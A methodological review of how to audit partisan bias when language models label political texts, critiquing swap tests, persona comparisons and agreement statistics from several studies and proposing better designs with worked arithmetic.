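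Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer concluded that people fall back on party names when a statement is ambiguous. But in the regressions in their appendix, no party's name had a detectably larger effect on ambiguous statements than on clear ones. The same arithmetic helps explain their result, because ambiguous statements lie close to a cut point, where an effect of the usual size is enough to change their label.

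The preprint compares the 45.6 points with an effect of 22 points for the human coders and concludes that party names sway models more than people. Both figures come from regressions with statement effects, but the comparison is unreliable because logistic regression measures an effect relative to the random variation in the labels. The human labels are single judgments by ten people who often disagreed, while the models' labels are majority votes over ten runs at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. If a name swayed a person and a model equally, the model's steadier labels would produce a larger coefficient. Comparing the 13.9 points with the human 22 would suggest that names sway people more, but this is also unreliable because the two figures come from different regressions. A fair comparison would use the change in the share of positive labels over the same 200 statements,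 for people and for each model separately.

The published version comes closer to this. Instead of comparing 45.6 with 22, Vallejo Vera and Driggers pooled the human and model labels and estimated a separate party effect for each model, and the results were more mixed. Both Llama models responded more strongly to the Greens' name than people did. With the Social Democrats' name, the OpenAI models gave positive labels about as often as people. The largest gaps were for the Freedom Party, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to shift towards a negative label. Some of that gap may not be due to the name, because the two OpenAI models were also more negative than the human coders when no party was named.

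The published version also counts changed labels, which is more informative than the coefficients. Among statements that GPT-4o labeled neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed 18% to positive and none to negative. Human labels changed in both directions at similar rates, as they would if different people had simply disagreed. This is good evidence that these models apply party reputations more uniformly than people do. The claim that party names also sway the models more strongly than people is well supported for the Freedom Party but doubtful in general.

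Instructions did little to weaken the effect. Prompts that asked the models to answer as an average citizen or one with little information slightly increased it. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so anyone who uses a current model will have to repeat the test.

### Many politicians in the same sentences

Elbouanani and colleagues used politicians' names instead of parties, on a far larger scale. They inserted 1,319 names into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the named person. The sentences were split evenly between the three sentiments, and each had a male and a female version. The models were GPT-4o mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen (7B and 72B). They tested each model in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which gave 593,550 labels per model in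 each language, or nearly 25 million in all.

They summarised the results with an inconsistency score:

IC = (1/m) Σ H(Yᵢ)

Here m is the number of sentences, Yᵢ is the set of labels that sentence i receives under all the names, and H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If p is the share of names under which a sentence receives a given label, H is the sum of −p log p over the three labels. With logarithms to base 2, a sentence that gets the same label under every name scores 0, one whose labels split three to one between two labels scores 0.81, and one whose labels split evenly between two scores 1.

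A small invented example shows what this score leaves out. Four models label one sentence, with two left-wing and two right-wing names.

| Model | Left name 1 | Left name 2 | Right name 1 | Right name 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | positive | negative | negative | 1 |
| B | negative | negative | positive | positive | 1 |
| C | positive | negative | positive | negative | 1 |
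| D | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | 0 |

Model A favours the left, model B favours the right, and model C responds to something unrelated to party, perhaps the gender or nationality of the names. Entropy cannot distinguish the three because it depends only on how many names receive each label, not on which names do. It also doesn't reflect the order of the labels, so a split between positive and negative gets the same score as one between positive and neutral. Model D gets a perfect score even if the sentence is full of praise.

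Finding which side a model favours requires a signed measure, such as the average sentiment for left-wing names minus the average for right-wing ones. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used one in a related test. It attributed parliamentary motions to each party in turn and compared the models' votes with how they voted on the same motions when no party was named. In Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish data, the models were biased against right-wing conservative parties. But voting on a motion is a different task from coding it, and the models were old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3-8B.

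Elbouanani and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they averaged sentiment by political alignment. The models gave more positive sentiment to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative sentiment to those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They were also larger in Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B than in the smaller models of the same families, so an auditor should not assume that a more capable model will be more even-handed. Yeste and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Elbouanani and others, with 1.9 billion data points, that again found models penalising right-wing politicians and favouring left-wing ones.

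The 2025 result is less clear-cut than its averages suggest. In the significance tests for GPT-4o mini in Arabic, far-right politicians fare better than ordinary right-wing ones, so treatment does not change steadily from left to right. For the same model, all the p-values in the appendix are identical for English and Chinese, so at least one of those tables must be a copying error.

The prompt is a more serious concern. It included nine worked examples, most of which named real politicians. One example labels Marine Le Pen, the leader of the French far right, "negative", though the sentence says only that two candidates will court the voters who backed her ideas. An example like this may teach the model to treat a name harshly when the test is meant to measure whether it already does, so examples in a swap test should use invented people.

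### Replacing names as a remedy

If names distort the labels, a researcher can remove the names before coding. Elbouanani and colleagues tested this by replacing each politician's name with one that GPT-4 invented to match the politician's gender, birth year and country of origin. With the invented names, the differences in average sentiment between political alignments largely disappeared, the labels became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The result also indicates that the models had been reacting to who the politicians were more than to their gender or nationality.

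Some bias remained with invented names. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and the models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. "Vladimir" appears three times among the ten invented names with the worst scores. These differences are small, but matching each invented name to the original politician turns them into differences between parties. Men make up 90% of the far-right politicians in the sample and a smaller share of the left, so the left keeps a slight advantage even with invented names. A researcher can prevent this by assigning invented names at random, from one pool for all parties, and adjusting the pronouns.

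Neutral placeholders avoid invented names, but they have to keep different people distinct. If every name gets the same placeholder, "John said that Mary Johnson was responsible" becomes "Person said that Person was responsible", and readers can't tell who blamed whom. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper on an entry in a competition to detect evasive answers by politicians, gives this example and therefore also describes numbered placeholders, which keep the same number for the same person throughout a question and its answer. The system used software to find names, so a researcher who copies the method should check a sample by hand for missed names.

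Removing the name may still leave the speaker easy to identify. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models judge international conflicts, tested this by asking models to pick the two countries in each disguised text from a list of candidates. When the disguise covered only the countries' names, one model, GLM-4.7, identified both countries in 45% of the texts about active conflicts. Also replacing the words for nationalities, the capitals, the leaders and the characteristic places reduced this to 10%. *Poli-Bias* also disguised fictional countries to measure the effect of the placeholders themselves. Disguising real countries lowered the scores of the main judge, a Claude model, by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for fictional ones, so most of the change came from hiding the countries' identities.

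The same check works for parties. After removing the names, a researcher asks the model to guess the party behind each text. If it guesses well above chance, the coding is not fully blind, and the researcher also has to remove slogans, colleagues' names and phrases such as "our government". Eventually these removals damage the text. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of the three leaders and their parties but kept those of other politicians, because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have had little content left without them.

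### Expectation and favour

A model may read a Green statement as welcoming to immigrants because it favours the Greens or because it expects Greens to welcome immigrants. The Austrian test cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict that the Greens' name will make labels more positive and the Freedom Party's name will make them more negative. "Positive" in this test means positive about immigration, which a voter who wants tighter borders would not consider favourable to the party.

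An experiment on nationality shows that expectations about a source can strongly affect how models rate a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, which included no source, "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, and a named AI model. The 192,000 ratings isolate the effect of the source, but the experiment did not vary party, and agreeing with a text is a different task from coding it.

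Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but a simple dislike of Chinese sources does not explain all of their results. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed about 1 point more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with the same statements without a source.

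DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model may therefore have lowered the score because the statement didn't match the view expected of the speaker. A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its answer, but this one fits the change of sign between topics better than general hostility does.

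In this example the expectation worked against the statement, whereas in the Austrian test it pulled ambiguous statements towards the party's usual position. An auditor therefore cannot assume that expectations shift labels in the same direction. According to Yeste and colleagues, Park and Kim found in 2025 that a news outlet's name also pulls a model's rating of an unchanged article towards the outlet's known political leaning. Whether that is a reasonable inference or a prejudice depends on what the codebook allows.

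### A design that separates them

An auditor can distinguish reliance on parties' expected positions from favouritism by running the swap test on at least two issues where those positions are reversed. In Austria, for example, the Greens are more welcoming than the Freedom Party on immigration and more hostile to building motorways. The auditor can collect vague statements on both issues, attribute each statement to both parties in turn, and ask the model whether it is positive or negative about immigration or motorways. If the model relies on expected positions, the Greens' name will push labels towards "positive" on immigration and "negative" on motorways. If the model favours the Greens by giving them the friendlier-sounding label, their name will push labels towards "positive" on both issues.

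Suppose that positive labels are 30 points more common under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's on immigration, and 22 points less common on motorways. If the expectation effect E is equally strong on both issues, and the favour effect F is the same on both, then:

E + F = 30 and −E + F = −22

Adding the two equations gives F = 4, and subtracting them gives E = 26. An auditor who tested only immigration would have seen a 30-point gap and might have called all of it favouritism, when 26 of those points come from expectation.

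The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal strength. If expectation added 30 points on immigration and 22 on motorways, the same results would appear without any favour. Using more issues makes the estimate safer. An auditor can take each party's known position on ten or more issues from an expert survey, such as the Chapel Hill survey that Chen and colleagues used, and plot the effect of the name against the expected difference between the parties. The slope of the line measures expectation, and its height where experts see no difference between the parties measures favour. Including some issues with no expected difference makes the estimate of favour more precise. The second set of Austrian statements comes close to this case, and the models' labels for it showed no systematic difference between parties, which suggests that expectation caused most of the effect on immigration.

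This design misses one form of favouritism. A model whose outputs support immigration and public transport might favour the Greens by interpreting their statements as closer to its own positions. This would raise "positive" labels on immigration and lower them on motorways, as would expectations about the party's views. To detect this favouritism, the auditor needs issues on which the favoured party's known position differs from the model's, or a second label with a clear good and bad end, such as whether the statement is civil. Expectations can also affect civility labels if a party has a reputation for rudeness, so the second label can supplement the issues where positions differ but not replace them.

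Even a clear favour effect is not yet selective processing in the strict sense, because that requires the size of the shift to depend on the coder's own side. A swap test can measure this if coders from opposite sides judge the same versions. Yeste and colleagues built their Spanish test this way. They asked each persona, in a separate call, to place itself on a left-right scale, and never showed the answer to the model when it judged the posts. For each pair of leaders, with A standing to the left of B, they then calculated:

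(Δ_A − Δ_B) among left-wing personas − (Δ_A − Δ_B) among right-wing personas

Here Δ is the change in support when a leader's name replaces the anonymous version. Anything all the personas share, including a general dislike of Abascal, cancels out. A positive result means left-wing personas treat A more favourably, relative to B, than right-wing personas do. The result was positive for all three pairs of leaders. Left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least and Abascal most, while right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least and Sánchez most. On corruption, every name reduced support in every group, whereas on the other topics the name of the leader closest to the group politically generally reduced it little or not at all.

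This pattern fits the definition of selective processing, although the personas were expressing support, not applying a codebook. Yeste and colleagues ran the test in October and November 2026, but they used a small model with assigned personas and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so the results offer little evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 code text without a persona.

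## Comparing partisan personas on partisan news

An auditor can have one model code the same texts as a Democrat and then as a Republican, rather than changing the name attached to each text. Kang and colleagues did this with cable news from the 2020 presidential campaign and concluded that partisan personas show stronger bias on content that suits their side. Their published averages do not support that conclusion, because they compared one persona's scores for one channel with the other persona's scores for the other channel. Personas that leaned by the same amount on all content would give the same result.

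The figures discussed here come from the February 2025 preprint. When Kang and colleagues published the study in *Social Science Computer Review* that December, they narrowed the abstract's stated aim from advancing content analysis to advancing automated content analysis.

### Six versions of one coder

Kang and colleagues collected transcripts of regular shows on Fox News, which leans conservative, and MSNBC, which leans liberal. The shows aired between June and October 2020 and mentioned both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Because a text's length can affect a model's coding, they kept only transcripts of 7,500 to 8,000 words. This left 242 from MSNBC and 259 from Fox, and they randomly selected 242 of the Fox transcripts. They cut each transcript into chunks of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked the model to score the sentiment towards each candidate from −2 (very negative)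 to 2 (very positive).

The model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now several generations old, at temperature zero. Three of the six coders used the original model, one without a persona, one as a Democrat and one as a Republican. The other three repeated this setup with a copy that Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned on survey answers from 5,750 Americans. The American National Election Studies collected these answers between 2020 and 2022. They covered age, gender, race, education, income, political ideology, views of how liberal or conservative each party is, and trust in Fox News and MSNBC.

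These data included no coded transcripts, so the model could learn from them which Americans hold which views but not how to score a broadcast. They may also have strengthened the model's association between each party and the channel its voters trust. This association could affect the scores because a full transcript usually contains hosts' names and other clues to the channel.

Kang and colleagues created one persona for each party, based on Pew Research Center reports about typical voters. The Democrat was a Black woman in her 20s with a college degree and a middle income. The Republican was a white man in his 50s with a high school degree and an upper-middle income.

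| Coder | Fox: Biden | Fox: Trump | Fox: Biden minus Trump | MSNBC: Biden | MSNBC: Trump | MSNBC: Biden minus Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.34 | 0.37 | −0.71 | 0.16 | −0.74 | 0.90 |
| Democrat | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.82 |
| Republican | −0.59 | 1.17 | −1.76 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned default | −0.30 | 0.52 | −0.82 | 0.21 | −0.67 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned Democrat | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.96 | 1.15 |
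| Fine-tuned Republican | −0.42 | 1.32 | −1.74 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −0.20 |

Every coder rated Fox as kinder to Trump than to Biden, and all but the fine-tuned Republican coder rated MSNBC as kinder to Biden. Differences between coders explain 29% of the variation in the Biden-minus-Trump scores on Fox and 20% on MSNBC.

Kang and colleagues write in their supplement that fine-tuning did not significantly change how much bias the personas added. Their pairwise tests support this for Fox but not for MSNBC, where fine-tuning moved the Democrat persona 0.33 points further towards Biden and the Republican persona 0.35 points further towards Trump (both p < 0.01).

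### Agreement within and between personas

Kang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between every pair of coders on a random sample of 224 chunks, half from each channel.

| | Default | Democrat | Republican | Fine-tuned default | Fine-tuned Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.73 | | | | |
| Republican | 0.36 | 0.07 | | | |
| Fine-tuned default | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.44 | | |
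| Fine-tuned Democrat | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.55 | |
| Fine-tuned Republican | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.26 | −0.18 |

The two Democrats agreed closely (0.85) and the two Republicans fairly well (0.68). Agreement between a Democrat and a Republican was never much above chance and was below chance in two of the four pairings.

In ordinary content analysis, an alpha near zero means the coding has failed, and the researcher rewrites the codebook or retrains the coders until they agree. Kang and colleagues argue that forcing agreement in this way can destroy information. If the members of each of two communities agree among themselves but the communities disagree with each other, the text supports two stable readings. They propose recording each community's reading, measuring agreement within and between communities, and then studying how the readings relate, for example whether they differ more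 on some kinds of content than on others.

Kang and colleagues think the problem is more urgent with language models, because a model that matches two like-minded research assistants can pass validation and then cheaply apply their viewpoint to a whole archive. Recruiting human coders from every relevant community is expensive, so they suggest simulating those coders with personas.

There is only weak evidence that personas can supply separate readings, even for labels that describe a reaction, where such readings make sense. The two Democrats in the agreement table are the same model with the same persona, before and after fine-tuning, so comparing them is more like testing one coder twice than comparing two members of a community. Their alpha of 0.85 mainly shows that fine-tuning on survey data did not change the labels much.

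In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between personas with real political differences. They took 200,000 short persona descriptions, had models answer a political questionnaire as each persona, and kept 400 per model whose answers were consistently extreme. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B then adopted each of these personas and judged whether 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups were hateful. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

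Average agreement was 0.58 to 0.65 between personas of the same political leaning and 0.41 to 0.56 between personas of different leanings. The communities that Kang and colleagues describe appear in these labels, but they are loose. Two left-wing personas can disagree about many posts, so a single persona does not reliably represent a party.

### Wasserstein distance and the main result

Kang and colleagues then asked whether the fine-tuned Democrat and the fine-tuned Republican disagree more on congruent content. They compared the two sets of Biden-minus-Trump scores, which can run from −4 to 4, by their Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting each list, pairing the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and averaging the differences:

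W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th lowest scores in the two lists. The result is the average distance that the scores in one list would have to move to turn it into the other. In three invented examples, two coders each score the same four texts:

| Example | Coder A | Coder B | Difference in means | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0, 1, 1, 2 | −3, −2, −2, −1 | 3 | 3 |
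| Different spread | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |

The distance detects a difference in spread that the means don't show. But it is zero for the reversed scores, even though the coders disagree about every text, because sorting removes the link between each text and its score. It also has no sign, so it can't show which coder was more favourable to Biden.

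The distance between the Democrat's scores for MSNBC and the Republican's scores for Fox (congruent content) was 3.38, or 42% of the largest possible value. The distance between the Democrat's scores for Fox and the Republican's for MSNBC (incongruent content) was 0.88, or 11%. Kang and colleagues infer that partisan readings diverge on like-minded media and converge on opposing media, and connect this to research on political polarisation.

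The figure of 3.38 does not quite fit the published table. When nearly all of one coder's scores lie above the other's, the Wasserstein distance is close to the difference in means, which here is 2.89. Given the published means and standard deviations, the distance could not exceed about 3.3, however the scores were distributed. Kang and colleagues may have calculated it from single chunks, which vary more than whole transcripts, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the congruent distance is much larger than the incongruent one, and interpreting that difference is the bigger problem.

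### Why a constant lean gives the same pattern

Kang and colleagues did not make the following calculation, but their means are enough for it. Write D for the fine-tuned Democrat's average Biden-minus-Trump score and R for the fine-tuned Republican's, with a subscript M for MSNBC and F for Fox. The gap between the personas on congruent content is D_M − R_F = 1.15 − (−1.74) = 2.89. On incongruent content it is D_F − R_M = −0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.10. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives:

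(D_M − R_F) − (D_F − R_M) = (D_M − D_F) + (R_M − R_F)

2.89 − 0.10 = 1.25 + 1.54 = 2.79

On the right-hand side, each bracket compares one persona's scores for the two channels. Any competent coder will rate MSNBC as more favorable to Biden than Fox is, so both brackets will be large whatever the coder's politics. The quantity is therefore the sum of two measurements of the difference between the channels, not a measure of partisan processing.

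The fine-tuned default coder averaged 0.88 on MSNBC and −0.82 on Fox. Suppose that each persona has a constant lean, which moves every score 0.75 points towards its own side. The Democrat's averages become 1.63 and −0.07, and the Republican's become 0.13 and −1.57. The personas are then 3.20 points apart on congruent content and 0.20 on incongruent content, even though neither treats the two kinds of content differently.

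The pattern requires the constant lean, because without it the personas would be equally far apart in both comparisons. So Kang and colleagues found that the personas changed the labels, but not that the change was larger on congruent content.

### Measuring each persona's shift

The default coder scored all 484 transcripts, so it can serve as the comparison coder. Subtracting its averages from each persona's averages shows how far the persona moved the scores towards its own side. A positive number in the last column would support Kang and colleagues' conclusion.

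| Persona | Shift on congruent channel | Shift on incongruent channel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Democrat | 0.27 | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| Fine-tuned Republican | 0.92 | 1.08 | −0.16 |
| *Fine-tuned average* | *0.60* | *0.90* | *−0.30* |
| Democrat | −0.08 | 0.49 | −0.57 |
| Republican | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| *Average without fine-tuning* | *0.49* | *0.62* | *−0.13* |

The published conclusion is based on the fine-tuned personas, which shifted more on incongruent content. Without fine-tuning, the Republican shifted more on Fox than on MSNBC, while the Democrat barely differed from the default coder on MSNBC and moved half a point towards Biden on Fox. Only the Republican without fine-tuning, one of the four personas, therefore behaved as Kang and colleagues describe.

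The widths of their confidence intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for each of the two average differences, if every score is independent. With that standard error, the difference of −0.30 is probably not noise, but the difference of −0.13 could easily be.

Most of the difference comes from the scores for Trump. On MSNBC, the fine-tuned default coder gave him −0.67 and the fine-tuned Republican coder gave him 0.26, while their scores for Biden differed by only 0.15. Few Republican viewers would have thought that MSNBC portrayed Trump favourably in the summer of 2020. In the hostile media research, partisans erred in the other direction, judging coverage to be more hostile to their side than it was.

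A likely explanation is that the persona's opinion of Trump affected its scores for how the channel portrayed him. The task was to rate "sentiment" towards each candidate, which a model playing a Republican could take to include the Republican's own sentiment. An auditor can test this by asking about the portrayal and the persona's opinion separately.

### What the averages leave open

These numbers are a reason to reject the published inference, but they do not establish that the personas process incongruent content more selectively. One difficulty is that the scale is bounded. A persona has the least room to move towards its own side on congruent content, so the scale may hide part of the shift there. For example, if the default coder already gives Trump a 2 in a Fox chunk, a Republican persona can't score him any higher, whereas it can raise a −1 in an MSNBC chunk by three points.

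The two sets of transcripts also come from different shows and may cover different events. If personas react more strongly to stories about the pandemic than to stories about polling, and one channel ran more pandemic stories, the shift will differ between channels for reasons unrelated to congruence. Readers cannot tell from averages whether this happened, or whether a persona moved most scores a little or a few scores a lot.

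The personas differ in party, age, race, sex, education and income all at once, so the results cannot attribute their disagreement to party alone. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), which studies simulated social media users, suggests that party is the main cause. It removed statements from detailed personas played by GPT-4o mini, and the gap in their feelings towards the two parties and their candidates shifted only when the party identification was removed. However, a party label should matter most for questions about parties, and the rest of the description may matter more for scoring a news broadcast than it does for those questions.

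### Why the default coder resembles the Democrat

Without fine-tuning, the default coder agreed more with the Democrat persona (alpha = 0.73) than with the Republican persona (alpha = 0.36). After fine-tuning, the alphas were 0.55 and 0.26. Kang and colleagues interpret this as support for earlier findings that language models lean liberal.

A researcher who uses this default coder will get labels closer to the Democrat persona's, which is a good reason to check its errors separately for each party. But the alphas measure how closely the default coder agrees with each persona, and one persona may be less accurate than the other. Averaged over both channels, the Republican instruction moved the original model's scores 0.90 points towards Trump, while the Democrat instruction moved them only 0.20 points towards Biden.

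That asymmetry may arise because the default coder already leans towards the Democrats, so the Democrat instruction changes little. Or the default coder may be roughly accurate and the Republican persona a caricature. Models do exaggerate partisans. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* found that the complete personas were more polarised in their feelings about parties and candidates than the survey respondents. Both explanations predict the same alphas, so only a comparison with carefully made human labels can tell them apart.

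High agreement with the Democrat persona is also not evidence of selective processing by the default coder. Either a constant lean towards Biden or correct labels combined with an exaggerated Republican persona would produce the same agreement.

### A better design

The main repair is to have both personas and the default coder judge the same texts, and to calculate a shift for every text before averaging anything:

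shift = k × (persona's score − default coder's score)

Here k is 1 for a Democrat and −1 for a Republican, so a positive shift always favours the persona's own side. The average shift on congruent texts minus the average shift on incongruent texts measures selective processing relative to the default coder. Kang and colleagues already had the scores needed to calculate this. Working text by text also lets the auditor compare texts on the same subject, and repeat the analysis on texts where the default coder's score leaves equal room to shift in both directions.

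The default coder should not be the only baseline, because adopting any persona can change a model's answers. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman et al., 2026) asked six small, older open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models had 4 to 9 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For tweets without persuasion techniques, the average rating was 2.92 for "a typical social media user", 3.36 for a left-leaning user and 3.43 for a right-leaning one.

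Both partisan prompts raised endorsement by about half a point, so an auditor who compared only one of them with the neutral prompt would have mistaken a general effect for a partisan one. An auditor could measure how much of a shift comes from playing a role by adding a persona with the same demographic details but no party.

Antelmi and colleagues also show why the texts need a known political side. On tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the right-leaning personas' average stayed at 3.43 while the left-leaning personas' average fell to 2.41. They estimated this interaction properly by having every persona judge the same tweets. But they classified the tweets by persuasion technique, not by which side the tweets favoured, so the right-leaning personas may have been more tolerant of loaded language or simply liked what these tweets said.

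Each party also needs several personas. The simplest way to separate party from demographics is to write, say, ten demographic profiles and make a version of each for both parties. The two versions of a profile then differ only in party, and the spread across profiles shows how much the result depends on the choice of persona. The descriptions should also vary in length, because *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that longer and richer descriptions typically move larger models' answers on a political test further from the answers they give without a persona.

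The auditor should say which population the profiles represent. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to 2025. They found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population.

In the Reddit experiment by Civelli and colleagues, which used such a design, many left-wing and right-wing personas judged the same posts, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. Because "hateful" has no political direction, the comparison needs no default coder. The table shows the share of posts that each side's personas labelled hateful. The last column is the left-minus-right gap for attacks on Democrats minus the same gap for attacks on Republicans.

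| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left / right personas | Attacks on Republicans: left / right personas | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% / 41.5% | 51.2% / 40.6% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.8% / 44.4% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 11.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9% / 49.0% | 55.5% / 68.0% | 28.4 points |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas were stricter about both kinds of post, which is close to a constant shift. In the two larger models, personas on each side more often recognised hate when it targeted their own side. This is much better evidence than the cable news comparison that personas can process content selectively, although the models date from 2024 and the personas were deliberately extreme. The effect may also grow with model size, but three models from two families are too few to establish that.

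None of this shows that real partisans would give the same labels. To test this, the auditor has to recruit Democrats and Republicans to code a sample of the same texts, and calculate the same interaction for them. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, made a similar comparison with 176 American Republicans. Each person rated ten MSNBC opinion headlines, some in the original wording and some after OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The same model also simulated a Republican with each participant's age, gender, race and questionnaire scores.

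The milder wording had no detectable effect on people. Trust in the headlines rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale among people and 0.27 among the simulated Republicans. Perceived bias against conservatives fell by 0.09 points among people and 0.44 among the simulations. Feroz and Kunst repeated the test with five other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and those simulations also responded to the milder wording.

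Familiarity with the topic did predict people's trust, but it made almost no difference to the simulated participants. So a persona can have the right party and demographics and still react to features of a text that real partisans ignore. In a second experiment, with more thorough rewriting, people's and simulations' responses generally shifted in the same direction. But GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3 wrongly predicted that liberals would react against the rewritten headlines.

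The human sample must also come from the right period. Yeste and colleagues compared the preferences of their Spanish personas with 48 monthly surveys by Spain's public polling institute. Right-wing respondents ranked the three leaders in the same order as the right-wing personas (Feijóo, Abascal, Sánchez) in every survey from April 2022 to December 2024. They did so in only 4 of the 20 surveys since then, because Abascal caught up with Feijóo and often overtook him. The personas resembled the Spanish right around the model's cutoff of June 2024, so an auditor who checked them only against the older surveys would not have noticed that they were out of date.

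## Measuring errors by party and correcting the results

Swap tests and persona comparisons can show that a model's labels depend on party, but not which labels are wrong. To find that out, an auditor needs a gold sample, a random sample of texts that people have labelled carefully. Comparing the model's labels with the human ones gives the model's error rate for each party, and the auditor can use the same comparison to correct the results.

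### Errors that an accuracy score hides

In an invented example, a model labels posts by Democratic and Republican politicians as civil or uncivil. In each party, 40% of the posts are truly uncivil. The gold sample contains 200 posts from each party. To keep the arithmetic simple, its counts match the model's true error rates exactly.

| | Democratic posts | Republican posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts | 80 | 80 |
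| Hits (uncivil posts that the model labels uncivil) | 64 | 72 |
| Civil posts | 120 | 120 |
| False alarms (civil posts that the model labels uncivil) | 12 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% |
| Share of posts that the model labels uncivil | 38% | 51% |

The model's labels show a 13-point gap between two parties that do not differ, even though the model labels 334 of the 400 posts correctly. Many projects would accept that accuracy of 83.5%, and the separate figures are fairly close, at 86% for Democratic posts and 81% for Republican posts. Accuracy counts missed uncivil posts and false alarms equally, although misses lower the reported share of uncivil posts and false alarms raise it. The 16 misses and 12 false alarms among Democratic posts nearly cancel, but Republican posts have 30 false alarms and only 8 misses, which inflates their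 reported share.

The average error across both parties can mislead in the same way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case in which a model scores one political group too high and the other too low by the same amount. The average error is zero, but the reported difference between the groups is wrong by twice that amount, so errors of +3 and −3 points would make it wrong by 6 points.

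Something similar may have happened in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of comments on German parties' TikTok videos. Among the major parties, all four model annotators found the highest rate of anti-immigrant comments under the videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%), ahead of the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). Crowd workers, who labelled 5,000 of the comments, found roughly equal rates across parties (19% to 26%) and did not put the CDU/CSU above the AfD. Splitting the question into two simpler ones lowered the models' rates by 7 to 10 points for every party but left the ranking unchanged, so a prompt that improves the overall rate may not improve the comparison between parties. Part of the difference between the models and the crowd may arise because the crowd labelled only some of the comments. Hit and false alarm rates by party on those 5,000 comments would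 show how much.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, separates two sources of error. It treats the model as if it gave every post an incivility score and labelled as uncivil any post above a threshold. A model with low sensitivity gives civil and uncivil posts similar scores. A model with a low threshold calls posts uncivil on weak evidence. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

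d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of uncivil and civil posts, and a d′ of 0 means chance performance. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means that the model uses the label "uncivil" sparingly, and a negative c means that it uses the label readily.

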